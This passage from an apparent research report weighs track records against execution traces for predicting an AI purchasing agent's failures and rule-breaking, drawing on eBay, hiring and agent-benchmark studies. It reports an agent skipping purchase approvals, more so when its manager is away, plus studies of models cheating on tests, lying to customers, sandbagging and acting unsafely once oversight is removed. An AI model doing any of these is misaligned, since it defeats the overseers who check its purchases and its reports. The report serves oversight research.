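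The more a buyer has learned from the purchase, the more likely they are to then leave a rating. Hui, Klein and Stahl chose the remaining values to match patterns in eBay's data. With those values, the first buyer leaves a rating about 77% of the time after a good experience and 19% of the time after a bad one. Later, when there is little left to learn, these figures approach 74% and 7%. A missing rating is then about 1.8 times as likely after a sale by a low-quality seller. Buyers who understand this can therefore also learn from missing ratings.

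The 25 sales produce about 17 ratings on average. Even with no sales to go on, a buyer who assumed that every seller was high-quality would be right 69% of the time. The result also depends heavily on the model's details, and an earlier version of the paper, *When and Why Do Buyers Rate in Online Markets?*, put the number at about 100 sales. Both numbers come from simulations, and in the 2024 version buyers know about every sale, rated or not. eBay didn't show buyers a seller's total sales when Nosko and Tadelis studied it, so the 25-sale figure better reflects what the platform could achieve than what an ordinary shopper could.

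The main reason for caution is the size of the gap between the two types, 88% and 49%. With a gap that wide and every result visible, about 12 results are enough to classify each type correctly 95% of the time. Competing purchasing agents are likely to be much closer. Distinguishing a 96% success rate from a 94% one with the same accuracy takes about 1,300 orders, more than the manufacturer has placed.

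### What carries over to AI agents

The finding about silent buyers should hold for agents, because it concerns the people who report results, not the seller. The difference between experience and measured performance should hold too. Marketplace research also points to a risk in raising an agent's spending limit. *ReputationPro* (2013) describes a hypothetical seller with 198 good ratings for $1 SIM cards and two bad ones for phones that cost about $700 each. The seller's trust score is 0.99, but only 12% of the money was spent on purchases that turned out well.

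The hiring coefficients don't transfer to AI agents because they describe how well a method distinguishes between people, who all differ, whereas many agents are copies. If ten departments use the same model in the same harness, their records can count as one long record, though the records of ten clerks could not. A flaw in one department's agent is also probably present in all ten. If two vendors have built nearly identical agents on one model, even an excellent measure will show a low correlation, because there is little difference to predict.

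Structured interviews are the most successful hiring method, but they may be the least suitable for agents. They ask people to describe what they did in the past, and an agent can't remember past jobs unless its harness stores them. An agent could invent an answer if asked about a time when it exceeded its budget.

Employers and eBay also had much poorer evidence about behaviour than the manufacturer has. An employer sees an applicant at work for perhaps an afternoon, and eBay had to infer buyers' dissatisfaction from silence and angry words. The manufacturer has full traces of 1,000 orders and can replay the decisions in them. Traces could therefore predict behaviour better than work samples, which have a coefficient of 0.33.

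Agents are least comparable to people in how they change over time. Employees' performance usually changes gradually, so last year's figures help predict this year's. An agent that nobody alters might be steadier than any employee, but a model update can change it overnight, and the purchasing department might not notice until the orders look different.

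## Direct comparisons on AI agents at work

Several research teams have compared results and traces directly on AI agents. Most used programming tasks, in which an agent has to fix a reported fault in a project's code and automatic tests check whether it succeeded. They mostly studied whether a particular run will fail, given either the results of other attempts or the trace of the run itself, which is a narrower problem than the manufacturer's.

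### Repeated attempts at the same task

To find out what a trace adds, researchers need several attempts by the same model at the same task. If some succeed and others fail, the task's difficulty can't explain the difference. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed more than 160,000 runs from public datasets of repeated attempts.

AUROC compares failed runs with successful ones, and each comparison is either between two attempts by one model at one task or between runs that differ in model, task or both. If w is the share of comparisons within a model-task pair, then

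pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within pairs) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across pairs)

In the earlier example of two Django programming tasks, 18 of the 100 comparisons are within a task, so w is 0.18. The predictor that used only each task's failure rate scores 0.5 on those 18 comparisons and 81/82, or 0.988, on the rest. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. In a dataset with 500 tasks, w was about 0.0007, so pooled AUROC there depended almost entirely on comparisons between different tasks.

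### Other attempts against the current trace

The head-to-head comparison covers 6,727 runs by 17 models on tasks in ten fields. One forecast used only the results of the same model's other attempts at the same task, usually two. Another used only the full trace of the run in question.

| Evidence | Pooled AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of other attempts | 0.894 | 0.103 | 0.350 |
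| Trace of this attempt | 0.726 | 0.211 | 0.606 |
| Both | 0.923 | 0.103 | 0.340 |

Lower Brier scores and log losses are better. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. A log loss of 0.350 corresponds to a typical p of about 70%, and 0.606 to about 55%. About 58% of the runs failed, so giving every run a 58% chance of failure would have produced a Brier score of about 0.24 and a log loss of about 0.68. Forecasts based on the trace alone were only moderately better than that.

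The results of two other attempts at a task predicted an agent's result so well because its results on a given task seldom varied. In 78% of the model-task pairs, every attempt ended the same way. Adding the trace improved the ranking of runs slightly but barely changed the accuracy of the predicted probabilities.

This result favors track records, but mostly records of the task rather than the agent. Predictions based only on the benchmark's labels for each task's difficulty and field had an AUROC of 0.826. Predictions based only on which of the 17 models did the task had an AUROC of 0.568. The manufacturer's overall success rate of 96% would not help rank its orders, because the forecast would be the same for every order. The closest equivalent to the best-performing predictor is a record of near-identical orders, such as monthly orders of the same toner from the same supplier.

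The comparison settles that, on these tasks, the results of other attempts predict success better than the trace of the attempt itself, at least as the researchers' software read it. It does not test traces of earlier runs, which are what the manufacturer has. It also predicts task success and not rule-keeping, so an agent that bought the right monitors without asking would count as a success. Nothing in it shows whether 12 skipped confirmations forecast more of them. (Williams and colleagues did forecast misbehaviour in new OpenAI models, but by running those models on old conversations.)

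*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) provides the comparison a company needs when choosing between agents for the same job. Seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, each attempted the same 500 coding tasks once. When one model solved a task and another failed it, the models' failure rates on other tasks identified the one that failed with an AUROC of 0.72. Software that read the first 20 steps of the traces scored about 0.61.

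That software seems to have mainly detected which models were weak. It ranked the two runs correctly about 68% of the time when the generally weaker model failed, but only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, when the generally stronger one failed. Once a forecast included task difficulty and model ability, adding the trace lowered pooled AUROC by about 0.001.

These results favour an agent's record over a partial trace, but the programs that read the traces were simple. Most counted words and phrases, and the largest was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. An experienced buyer reading the same traces might notice more.

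### Telling good attempts from bad ones

In the largest dataset, which covers three older Llama models, traces contained some information about the particular attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured a within-task AUROC of 0.517 after two turns, 0.543 after five, 0.599 after ten and 0.653 after twenty. Fewer than half of the runs lasted twenty turns, so they also followed a fixed group of runs that all reached ten. In that group, AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the improvement did not come only from short runs dropping out.

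In a second dataset, of 67,074 runs by the stronger model Qwen3-Coder, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through turn twenty. The model's strength may explain the difference. Across the 17 models in the head-to-head comparison, failures were harder to predict for more capable models (correlation −0.66). AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Weak agents may fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a command that doesn't work, while strong ones may produce a plausible but wrong solution. If the pattern holds for newer models, the early steps of an order will probably give the manufacturer little warning of failure.

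Simple predictors trained on the internal activity of two open models did little better than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. Their within-task AUROC averaged 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. For one of these models, the data ruled out a value of about 0.554 or more, but a weaker signal could still exist.

They also retested published predictors. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a system that saves compute on benchmarks by ending a run once it can predict the result. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, before the agent had done anything, its pooled AUROC reached 0.72 but its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.500. After five steps, the within-task figure was still only 0.45 to 0.52. A predictor from *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) scored 0.507 within tasks after one turn. EarlyEval can still help estimate a benchmark score, because recognising hard tasks is useful there, but these results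 make it a poor basis for interrupting a particular run.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions from 147,002 runs in *Continue or Restart?*. They measured progress in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. After 20,000 tokens, within-task AUROC was about 0.50 for all four combinations of model and harness they tested, although 88% of the runs still going in the main dataset had tested some code. By 60,000 tokens, AUROC in that dataset had risen to 0.56, but only 23% of runs were still going. Even comparing the agent's finished edits with the correct solution gave an AUROC of only 0.62.

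Assunção co-wrote all three studies, and the main dataset in *Continue or Restart?* is the same set of 67,074 Qwen3-Coder runs, so the studies are not three independent confirmations.

### When stopping a run pays

Stopping a run that is going to fail saves money, but stopping one that would have succeeded loses the success and everything already spent on it. If the risk scores of failing and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm set to catch half the failures would also stop 43% of the successes at a within-task AUROC of 0.55, 8% at 0.84, and 2% at 0.93.

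Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated alarms of varying accuracy that could stop a run after five turns. They used recorded token use and results to count how many of 250 coding tasks an agent would solve on a fixed budget. Stopping runs began to help when the alarm's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. The real early alarms they had measured scored only 0.50 to 0.55. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect alarm didn't help at budgets from 2 million to 10 million tokens, though it did at 25 million.

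Past results were much more useful for deciding which tasks to attempt. With 2 million tokens, one agent solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn. It solved 162 when the order was based on another model's results on the same tasks and the average number of tokens each task used. Perfect knowledge of its own success rates would have raised that only to 173. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a company wouldn't know the average token use in advance.

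Restarting an agent from scratch is no better than stopping it. Srinivasan and colleagues compared restarting runs after 20,000 tokens with letting them continue, under the same total limit. In 216 of 224 set-ups, continuing either solved more tasks without using more tokens or solved as many with fewer. In one of these, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks, while restarting the lowest-scoring half of the runs solved 20.7%.

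The same paper describes a more successful system called FailFast–RestartSmart, which keeps the code edits from the abandoned run. With one model, this raised the share of tasks solved from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting without the edits reached only 66.8%, so most of the benefit came from keeping them.

The 0.84 to 0.93 threshold is for saving computing costs and doesn't apply to every kind of intervention. Suppose an employee's check of an order costs $10, always catches a mistake and saves $200 when it does. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5%. A weak warning sign that raised the chance from 4% to 6% would justify a check, though it would be a poor reason to cancel the order.

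### When warning signs appear

An agent's own doubts might be a better warning than the pattern of its actions, but mainly at the end of a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step of difficult research tasks, mostly long web searches. They tested five models on three sets of questions. Halfway through a run, neither stated confidence nor any measure calculated from the model's word probabilities had an average AUROC above 0.60. When 90% of the run was complete, all were still below 0.70. At the final step, stated confidence reached 0.85.

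Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to changes of direction. On one set of questions, the agent announced a new approach in 87% of runs, and did so 8.5 times per run on average. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% over its first four searches as it tried different combinations of clues. Those lower figures reflected searches that it then abandoned, and it finished at 95% after finding the right man, Francis L. Bartels.

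Stated confidence was also much too high. It averaged 77% halfway through the runs, but only 31% of them succeeded. Still, final confidence was useful for deciding whether to try again. Starting over after a low-confidence answer produced more correct answers, for a similar number of steps, than pausing to reconsider whenever confidence dropped during a run. Final confidence could come too late for a purchasing agent, which may already have paid by the last step. The manufacturer would have to ask the agent for its confidence just before it places the order.

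*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports useful signals much earlier. The researchers predicted failure after an agent's first search with an AUROC of 0.80 for one small model and 0.85 for another. But they had deliberately given the agents misleading search results in many of the runs. The first model scored 44.8 out of 100 on a standard measure of answer quality with accurate results and 4.7 with shuffled ones, so much of the prediction could consist of recognising which runs had received bad information. When the researchers left out the shuffled results and kept only the more plausible misleading ones, AUROC was still about 0.75. A similar check could warn the manufacturer that a supplier's website had returned the wrong product page, but it wouldn't necessarily predict mistakes in orders where the information was correct.

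*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of roughly 0.62 to 0.85 for predicting whether an agent using websites had already made a critical error that it would not go on to correct. The predictors used signs such as repeated actions and error messages, as well as inconsistent answers when the researchers asked the agent to make the same decision several times. This is closer to detecting a failure than to forecasting one, because the steps of a failed run count as sound until the error occurs. Detection is still useful, since an alarm that recognised a mistyped quantity before payment could prevent a wrong order, even if nobody could have foreseen the typing error.

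Both studies also pooled runs of different tasks, so some of their accuracy may come from recognising difficult tasks. *Last Step Matters* pooled different tasks too, which makes its weak early results more striking, because they didn't exceed 0.60 even though differences in difficulty could have raised them.

The type of work matters too. On command-line tasks, Li and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point, perhaps because an agent that has changed files can't abandon an approach as easily as one that has only read web pages. These results may differ from the near-chance results on coding because the coding studies compare attempts at the same task and don't use stated confidence. The halfway point of a run is also known only after the run ends, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed that measuring at such points can inflate results. One predictor had an AUROC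 of 0.630 a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that gave it about as much to read.

### What a finished trace adds

The manufacturer's traces come from finished orders, so it already has the results. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what a trace adds when the result is already available. In 1,255 runs, agents wrote software tests meant to expose a known bug. Anyone could see whether a test ran and failed on the faulty code, as it should. A hidden check then established whether the test passed after the real fix and still failed after an unrelated change. Only 29% of the tests that looked right passed the hidden check.

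A language model with 32 billion parameters scored each trace without seeing the results of either check. A forecast of the hidden result based only on the visible result and the cost of the run had an AUROC of 0.826, and adding the trace score raised it to 0.876. Among the tests that looked right, 42% of those with above-median trace scores passed the hidden check, compared with 17% of the rest. Traces can reveal defects that the visible result doesn't show, just as a trace might show that the agent never checked whether a cheap monitor had the right connection.

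The benefit depended on which model read the trace. Scores from three smaller models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, added nothing clearly distinguishable from zero, even when the largest of them reasoned before scoring. The trace score also added more for the weakest of the three agents (0.110) than for the strongest (0.012), and all three agents were small models. Most of the tests that passed the hidden check came from two software projects, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

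Yan and colleagues' figures don't really support their conclusion that eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent read, can replace most of the trace score. Adding the counts to a forecast based on the visible result and cost raised AUROC only from 0.826 to 0.827. The trace score did add less once the counts were in the forecast, but the forecast with both had an AUROC of 0.847, lower than the same forecast without the counts.

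### From earlier runs to later ones

There seems to be no published study that forecasts individual later runs from the traces and the results of earlier runs side by side. The nearest is Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcomes*, who predicted an agent's score on a whole benchmark from a small sample of its tasks. They reduced each trace to six measurements, including the number of steps, the share of failed tool calls and whether the agent checked its changes. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of predictions from 20 tasks:

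| Benchmark | Results only | Traces only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (using software tools) | 4.7 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 6.5 | 14.5 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 3.2 | 50.1 | 2.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing code) | 4.2 | 10.4 | 3.7 |
| APEX-Agents (professional work) | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

Results predicted scores better than traces did on every benchmark, and adding traces to results cut the remaining error by 4% to 12%. The comparison somewhat favours results, because the 20 tasks also count towards the score being predicted and make up more than a fifth of it on Terminal-Bench 2. The 50-point error on that benchmark is so large that the method must have failed, since guessing the average score for every agent would almost certainly have been more accurate. The gains from adding traces are small compared with how much the errors varied between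 different splits of the agents into training and test sets.

*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) got better predictions from individual decisions. The researchers calculated how likely each of 100 models was to take each action in 500 recorded runs of simulated household chores. This is similar to replay, except that they used the probabilities directly instead of sampling new actions. They then predicted a model's success rate on new chores from the success rates of models with similar probabilities. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.88, compared with 0.63 for predictions based on model size.

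The advantage was smaller in two other settings and disappeared on web-form tasks, where size predicted better. Fujikawa and colleagues did not compare their method with the most obvious alternative, a model's success rate on earlier chores. The method requires access to a model's probabilities, which a vendor may not provide.

The study's most relevant result for the manufacturer is that, on the household chores, models that gave similar probabilities to the recorded actions also tended to act alike when they ran on their own. This held after the researchers allowed for success rates and model size. An agent's individual decisions can thus help predict how it will act elsewhere in ways that its success rate does not. The study measured which actions the agents took and in what order, but not whether they asked permission when they should have.

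## Whether an agent's tendencies persist from task to task

Persistence is the degree to which differences between agents measured in one setting or period reappear in another. Both kinds of forecast depend on it. A 96% success rate is a reason to keep the purchasing agent only if agents that did well on past orders also tend to do well on later ones. The same goes for its 3% rate of skipped confirmations. Because the new limit will bring new kinds of orders, the manufacturer also needs the agent's habits to carry over from one kind of task to another.

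### Single acts and averages

Psychologists have long argued about whether people's tendencies persist across situations. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that behaviour in one situation poorly predicts behaviour in another, with correlations that seldom exceed 0.30. Someone who is punctual at work may be only slightly more likely than a less punctual colleague to pay bills on time. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is as unreliable a measure as a single exam question, and that averages of many acts correlate well with each other.

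The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much averaging helps. If single occasions correlate with one another at r, the reliability of an average of k occasions, which is its expected correlation with another such average, is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.3 and ten occasions, this gives 3/3.7, or about 0.81.

Mischel and Epstein could therefore both be right. The average of ten occasions correlates at 0.81 with the average of ten more, but at only 0.49 with one further act. Averaging more occasions would not raise the second figure above 0.55, the square root of the 0.3 correlation between single acts. An agent's breach rate may predict next year's breach rate well but still be a poor predictor of whether the agent will ask about the next order.

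Averaging also has to cover different situations. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) describes behaviour as the sum of a stable level, a response to the situation and noise, and adds a term for responses peculiar to one person. Suppose that 30% of the variation between purchasing agents comes from their general carefulness, 30% from how each responds to a particular kind of order, and 40% from chance. Single orders of different kinds then correlate at 0.3, and averages over ten kinds correlate at 0.81. But an average over one kind correlates with an average over another at no more than 0.5 (0.3/0.6), even with a million orders of each. A thousand orders for office equipment and standard parts are therefore better evidence about future orders of those kinds than about orders for industrial machinery.

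Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later proposed that the stable part of a person's behavior is an if-then pattern. One child may be aggressive when other children tease him and quiet when adults scold him, and another child the reverse. Their overall rates of aggression could be identical, yet a teacher who knew their patterns could predict how each would behave. If agents are like this, a single breach rate leaves out the stable part of their conduct.

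### Working style

Zhao and colleagues looked for such stable tendencies in AI agents. They collected 345,667 traces from 21 public benchmarks, removed unusable ones, and kept at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task type and harness. That left 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses, covering 12 task types, including customer service and computer security.

A language model labelled every step with the kinds of behaviour it contained, such as planning, reasoning or executing a command. From these labels the researchers computed 211 features of each run, including how much of it consisted of planning and how often planning followed reasoning. Word counts supplied another 107 features, such as the frequency of "we" and "please". After subtracting the average effect of each task type and harness, they put all 318 features through three filters:

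| Filter | Measure | Minimum | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable within a task | Agreement between two random halves of each model's runs | 0.7 | 179 |
| Consistent across tasks | Average correlation between models' scores on different task types | 0.3 | 118 |
| Distinguishes models | Share of the remaining variance that lies between models | 0.10 | 79 |

A third of the features that were stable within a task thus failed to carry over to other tasks, even by a lenient standard. Zhao and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.3 because correlations in human personality research rarely exceed it. But that ceiling applies to behaviour in specific situations. They correlated averages of many runs, which should agree more closely. The third threshold is also low, because a feature could pass even if 90% of its variance was between runs of the same model.

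Of the 31 surviving features based on actions, 19 had a cross-task correlation of at least 0.5, which is above the minimum. The share of behaviour devoted to planning is typical, with an agreement of 0.96 within a task and a correlation of 0.52 across tasks. Agreement within a task is so high that small samples can't explain the lower correlation across tasks. Some models generally plan more than others, but much of the difference between them is specific to the type of task.

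The 79 features reduce to six factors, two from actions and four from language. Planful models state what they will do next at almost every step, and deliberate ones analyse what they have just seen before acting. Talkative models write in full sentences. "Responsible" ones write as if working alongside the reader, often using "we", "please" and "thanks". Energetic models narrate their checking ("Great, I can see"), and absolutist ones use many words like "never" and "always". To see whether the factors depended on any one type of task, Zhao and colleagues left out each of the 12 types in turn. The two action factors reappeared every time, and the absolutist factor was the least stable. This shows that the same features group together across types of task, but not that each model keeps its place in the ranking.

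Planfulness was the only factor that correlated positively with task success (0.38). It also correlated with release date (0.42), so some of its link with success may only reflect that newer models are better at most things. The responsible factor correlated negatively with both success (−0.31) and release date (−0.68). This doesn't suggest that politeness causes failure, because the polite models are mostly old. Newer models were also less energetic (−0.53), talkative (−0.36) and deliberate (−0.24).

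The factors' names can mislead a buyer, because the factors describe working style and none measures honesty or rule-keeping. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is among the most "responsible" models in the study, but it broke procedure in 48 of 58 perfect runs in *Willful Disobedience*.

The labels behind the two action factors are also weak. When a person independently labelled 56 steps, agreement with the language model's labels was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of steps, but if the labeller consistently mistook one model's wordy style for planning, that model would appear to have a stable tendency to plan.

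### Asking the agent

A questionnaire would take much less effort than reading an agent's traces, but it seems to measure something else. Zhao and colleagues compared their factors with the models' answers to a standard personality test. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.11, compared with about 0.30 for people. Self-reported extraversion correlated with the energetic factor at 0.07, and self-reported agreeableness had a slight negative correlation with the responsible factor.

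Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, found a similar gap in conversation. They gave agents built on nine small open models demographic backgrounds, surveyed their opinions on topics such as taxes and soft drinks, and then had them talk in pairs. Another model scored each pair's final agreement from 1 to 5. With one of the models, agreement fell as expected, from 3.76 for pairs with identical opinions to 1.90 for opposed ones. But pairs that shared a strong liking reached 4.8, while pairs that shared an equally strong dislike reached only 2.6. Instructing agents to hold a firm stance made even opposed pairs agree slightly more. The study compared the agents with predictions from psychological theories, not with human pairs discussing the same topics, so people might also have fallen short.

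*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that the problem is general, because answering a question about a situation differs from acting in it over many steps with tools. The purchasing agent's assurance that it would always seek approval for a $3,800 order is therefore weak evidence compared with what it did on the 400 occasions when it had to seek approval.

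### Model or harness

Even a persistent tendency may come from the harness, the software around the model. *Automata from Agent Traces* concludes that the structure of agents' behaviour appears to depend more on the harness than on the model. The method labels each message in a trace by type, such as "search", "edit" or "submit". It then arranges all the sequences of labels in a tree and merges points from which the same continuations are possible. For one coding agent, this reduced 59,510 points to a map of 25 states. Across twelve datasets, the maps had between 7 and 43 states, and the number for each dataset was the same whichever traces the researchers used.

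That stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because in all twelve datasets the number of states is exactly one more than the number of action types, and the harness largely determines which actions exist. The map also records what an agent can do next but not how often it does so, so the number of states would be the same whether the agent asked for approval every time or half the time. Successful and failed runs fit the map equally well. Predicting failure required adding how often the agent visited each state and how unusual its moves were, and one would expect models to differ in those frequencies.

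Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, provide a more direct comparison, though of questionnaire answers. They gave four models and two agent frameworks a personality test before and after telling them about a setting, such as a bar or a workplace, or a life event, such as a divorce. Both frameworks, CAMEL and AutoGen, ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the stability of that model's scores depended on the software around it. When the model was told where it was, its conscientiousness score, out of a maximum of 60, typically fell by about 2 points on its own. The drop was around 4 to 6 points in CAMEL and nearly 20 in several settings in AutoGen.

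However, the test told the models to take the setting into account, so they may have changed their answers because they were following that instruction. Self-reports are also only weakly related to actions, so a 20-point drop in reported conscientiousness doesn't show that an AutoGen agent would become careless with orders.

Prompts can also affect an agent's behavior more than the choice of model does. *Stable Personas* (2026) gave models written characters to play and found that the assigned character accounted for about 90% of the variance in the traits they expressed, against 0.3% to 2.6% for the choice of model. The researchers deliberately made the characters different, and the model's share would have been larger if the characters had been nearly identical. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models on ordinary tasks that require tools. Agents usually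 chose the same tools in the same order when they repeated a task, and this consistency depended more on how well the researchers had specified the task than on which model they used.

This fits the finding that, on coding and other benchmarks, the task predicts success far better than the choice of model does. For the manufacturer, it means the 3% rate applies to an agent with a particular prompt and set of tools, and a vague instruction about approvals could contribute to that rate as much as the model does.

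### Honesty and rule-keeping

Several 2026 studies examined conduct that matters more to a buyer than style. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven models machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut that would raise the score without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated most often, in 76.1% of its solutions, and Kimi K2.5 least often, in 20.8%. The rate varied at least as much by task type, from 16.3% to 82.5%. Telling the models to avoid strategies that wouldn't generalise lowered cheating by only six percentage points.

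Difficulty seems to be part of the reason. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty tasks and found that more models tended to cheat on the harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that most of the five models it tested cheated more as games got harder. But in its two-player games, the choice of model affected cheating much more than how the prompt described the opponent, so not every change of situation has a large effect. When agents kept a memory from one game to the next, those that had started cheating tended to continue. A purchasing agent that can look up its earlier orders might likewise treat one unapproved purchase as a precedent.

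The closest evidence on confirmations comes from *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which tested agents that operate a phone. The table gives the share of unsafe runs for five of its eight models in two groups of scenarios, one about confirming before acting and the other labelled simply "Safety":

| Model | Confirmation | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.2% | 10.4% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 4.6% | 28.1% |
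| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 15.7% | 46.4% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 16.2% | 68.8% |

The two worst models are the same in both columns, but the best three are in a different order. Seed looks almost as safe as Claude on confirmations but is nearly three times as likely as Claude to be unsafe in the other group. The confirmation column also makes MobileAgent look better than it is, because 69% of its runs there counted as neither safe nor unsafe. A buyer could have used either column to reject the bottom two models, but not to choose among the rest. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tests of harmful answers, with rankings that were stable at the extremes but much less stable for fine-tuned models.

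Honesty also varies with the setting. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) put 18 models in the role of a customer-service agent whose employer would save money by denying customers what they were owed. Before each conversation, the researchers checked that the model knew the customer's rights, so they wouldn't mistake ignorance for lying. Nobody told the models to lie. Some rarely lied, while others did so in several of the eight kinds of business, which ranged from airline refunds to debt collection. Each model had only eight relevant cases per kind of business, at three levels of customer trust, so chance may explain some of the differences in how often a model lied from one kind of business to another.

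*DecepEval* (2026) found that the ranking of models by deception reversed between types of task. Models that seldom deceived under neutral conditions could also deceive often once they had an inducement. The manufacturer's record may therefore be a poor guide to how its agent would act under a stronger inducement, since the agent has had little to gain from breaking the spending limit on a printer.

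*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares the rankings of twelve models on four agent-safety tests. One test covered harmful requests, two covered malicious instructions hidden in documents or websites, and one covered breaking rules to reach a target. Agreement among the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, where four unrelated rankings would average 0.25.

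Part of that result may be an artefact. On one of the tests of hidden instructions, ten of the twelve models had a perfect score, so the test could hardly rank them. On the other, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro supposedly fell for every attack, although all three resisted all 50 attacks on the first. Li and colleagues calculated the success of attacks as one minus a "security" score. If that score ran in the opposite direction, their ranking would be reversed, and its correlation of −0.53 with rule-breaking would become positive.

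Such a mistake would not affect their other finding. The second test places the agent in several workplaces, including a bank and a travel agency. Model rankings in four of these correlated at 0.76 to 0.92, so 88% to 96% of pairs of models were in the same order, ignoring ties. Vulnerability to one kind of attack therefore carried over well from one workplace to another.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, also found that closely related behaviours are correlated. Models that refused harmful multi-step tasks tended to resist prompts designed to bypass their safety training, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. With 19 models, the plausible range was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. The study also shows that small samples can easily mislead. Among the first seven models, those that refused more harmful tasks seemed worse at recognising harmless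 traces (a correlation of −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02, and a quarter of random groups of seven showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Broader surveys disagree about whether models have a general tendency to behave well. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. In contrast, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found that 24 models' scores on 37 kinds of behaviour had an average correlation of 0.54, and that a single factor accounted for 60% of the variance. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) likewise traced much of the variation in its alignment test scores to a few shared factors.

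Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. The 37 scores come from one benchmark, while Desai and colleagues compared tests by many teams. They found that tests with a similar format sometimes agreed better than tests of the same concept. They also used only single questions and answers, so their result is less relevant to agents.

A general factor, if one exists, predicts some behaviours better than others. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, it correlated at 0.96 with strategic deception but at only 0.23 with sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and slightly negatively with self-preservation. A manufacturer worried about an agent skipping confirmations would do better to measure that behaviour directly than to rely on an overall alignment score.

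It should also measure them separately by situation, because agents' rule-keeping can follow an if-then pattern. *AURA-Eval* (2026) took cases in which an agent had behaved safely and changed one circumstance at a time. When the change increased the scale of the risk, 14 of 78 cases turned unsafe. When it removed human oversight, 45 of 86 did. In one example, models that had held back from sharing customers' personal data with outsiders went ahead once the user had authorised it in advance and become unavailable. (Some of that may be an honest reading of the user's permission.)

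Suppose the approving manager was away for 50 of the purchasing agent's 400 large orders, and 10 of the 12 skipped confirmations were among those 50. The agent would then have skipped 20% of confirmations when the manager was away and about 0.6% otherwise. If the manager is away for half of August's large orders, the best forecast for that month is about 10%, more than three times the overall rate.

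## Whether either kind of evidence survives a model update

Suppose the purchasing agent's vendor replaces the underlying model but keeps the product's name, price and login page. All the manufacturer's evidence, including any separate breach rate for days when the manager is away, comes from the old model, so the manufacturer has to decide how much of it still applies.

### What can change under the same name

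Besides the model, at least four parts of an agent can change without a new product name. The system prompt is the set of instructions the agent receives before every job. The agent's tools are the programs it can call, such as a supplier's catalogue or the payment system. Its memory consists of notes the harness saves from one job to the next. Skill files contain instructions for a particular kind of job, such as returning damaged goods, and the agent reads them when such a job comes up.

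| What changes | Evidence most in doubt | Evidence that probably still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How often the agent asks, checks its work or breaks a rule | Which kinds of order are difficult |
| System prompt | Rates of any behaviour that the edited lines mention | Results on jobs that those lines don't affect |
| Tools | Steps that used the old tool, and the list of things the agent can do wrong | Decisions that don't involve the new tool |
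| Memory | Runs from before the agent saved the notes it now reads | Runs that began with similar notes |
| Skill files | Results and decisions for that kind of job | Records of other kinds of job |

Any of these changes can have side effects. A new system prompt instruction to order quickly could make the agent less willing to wait for approval, even though the instruction doesn't mention approvals. Memory is the hardest to track, because it can change with every job and nobody announces a new version.

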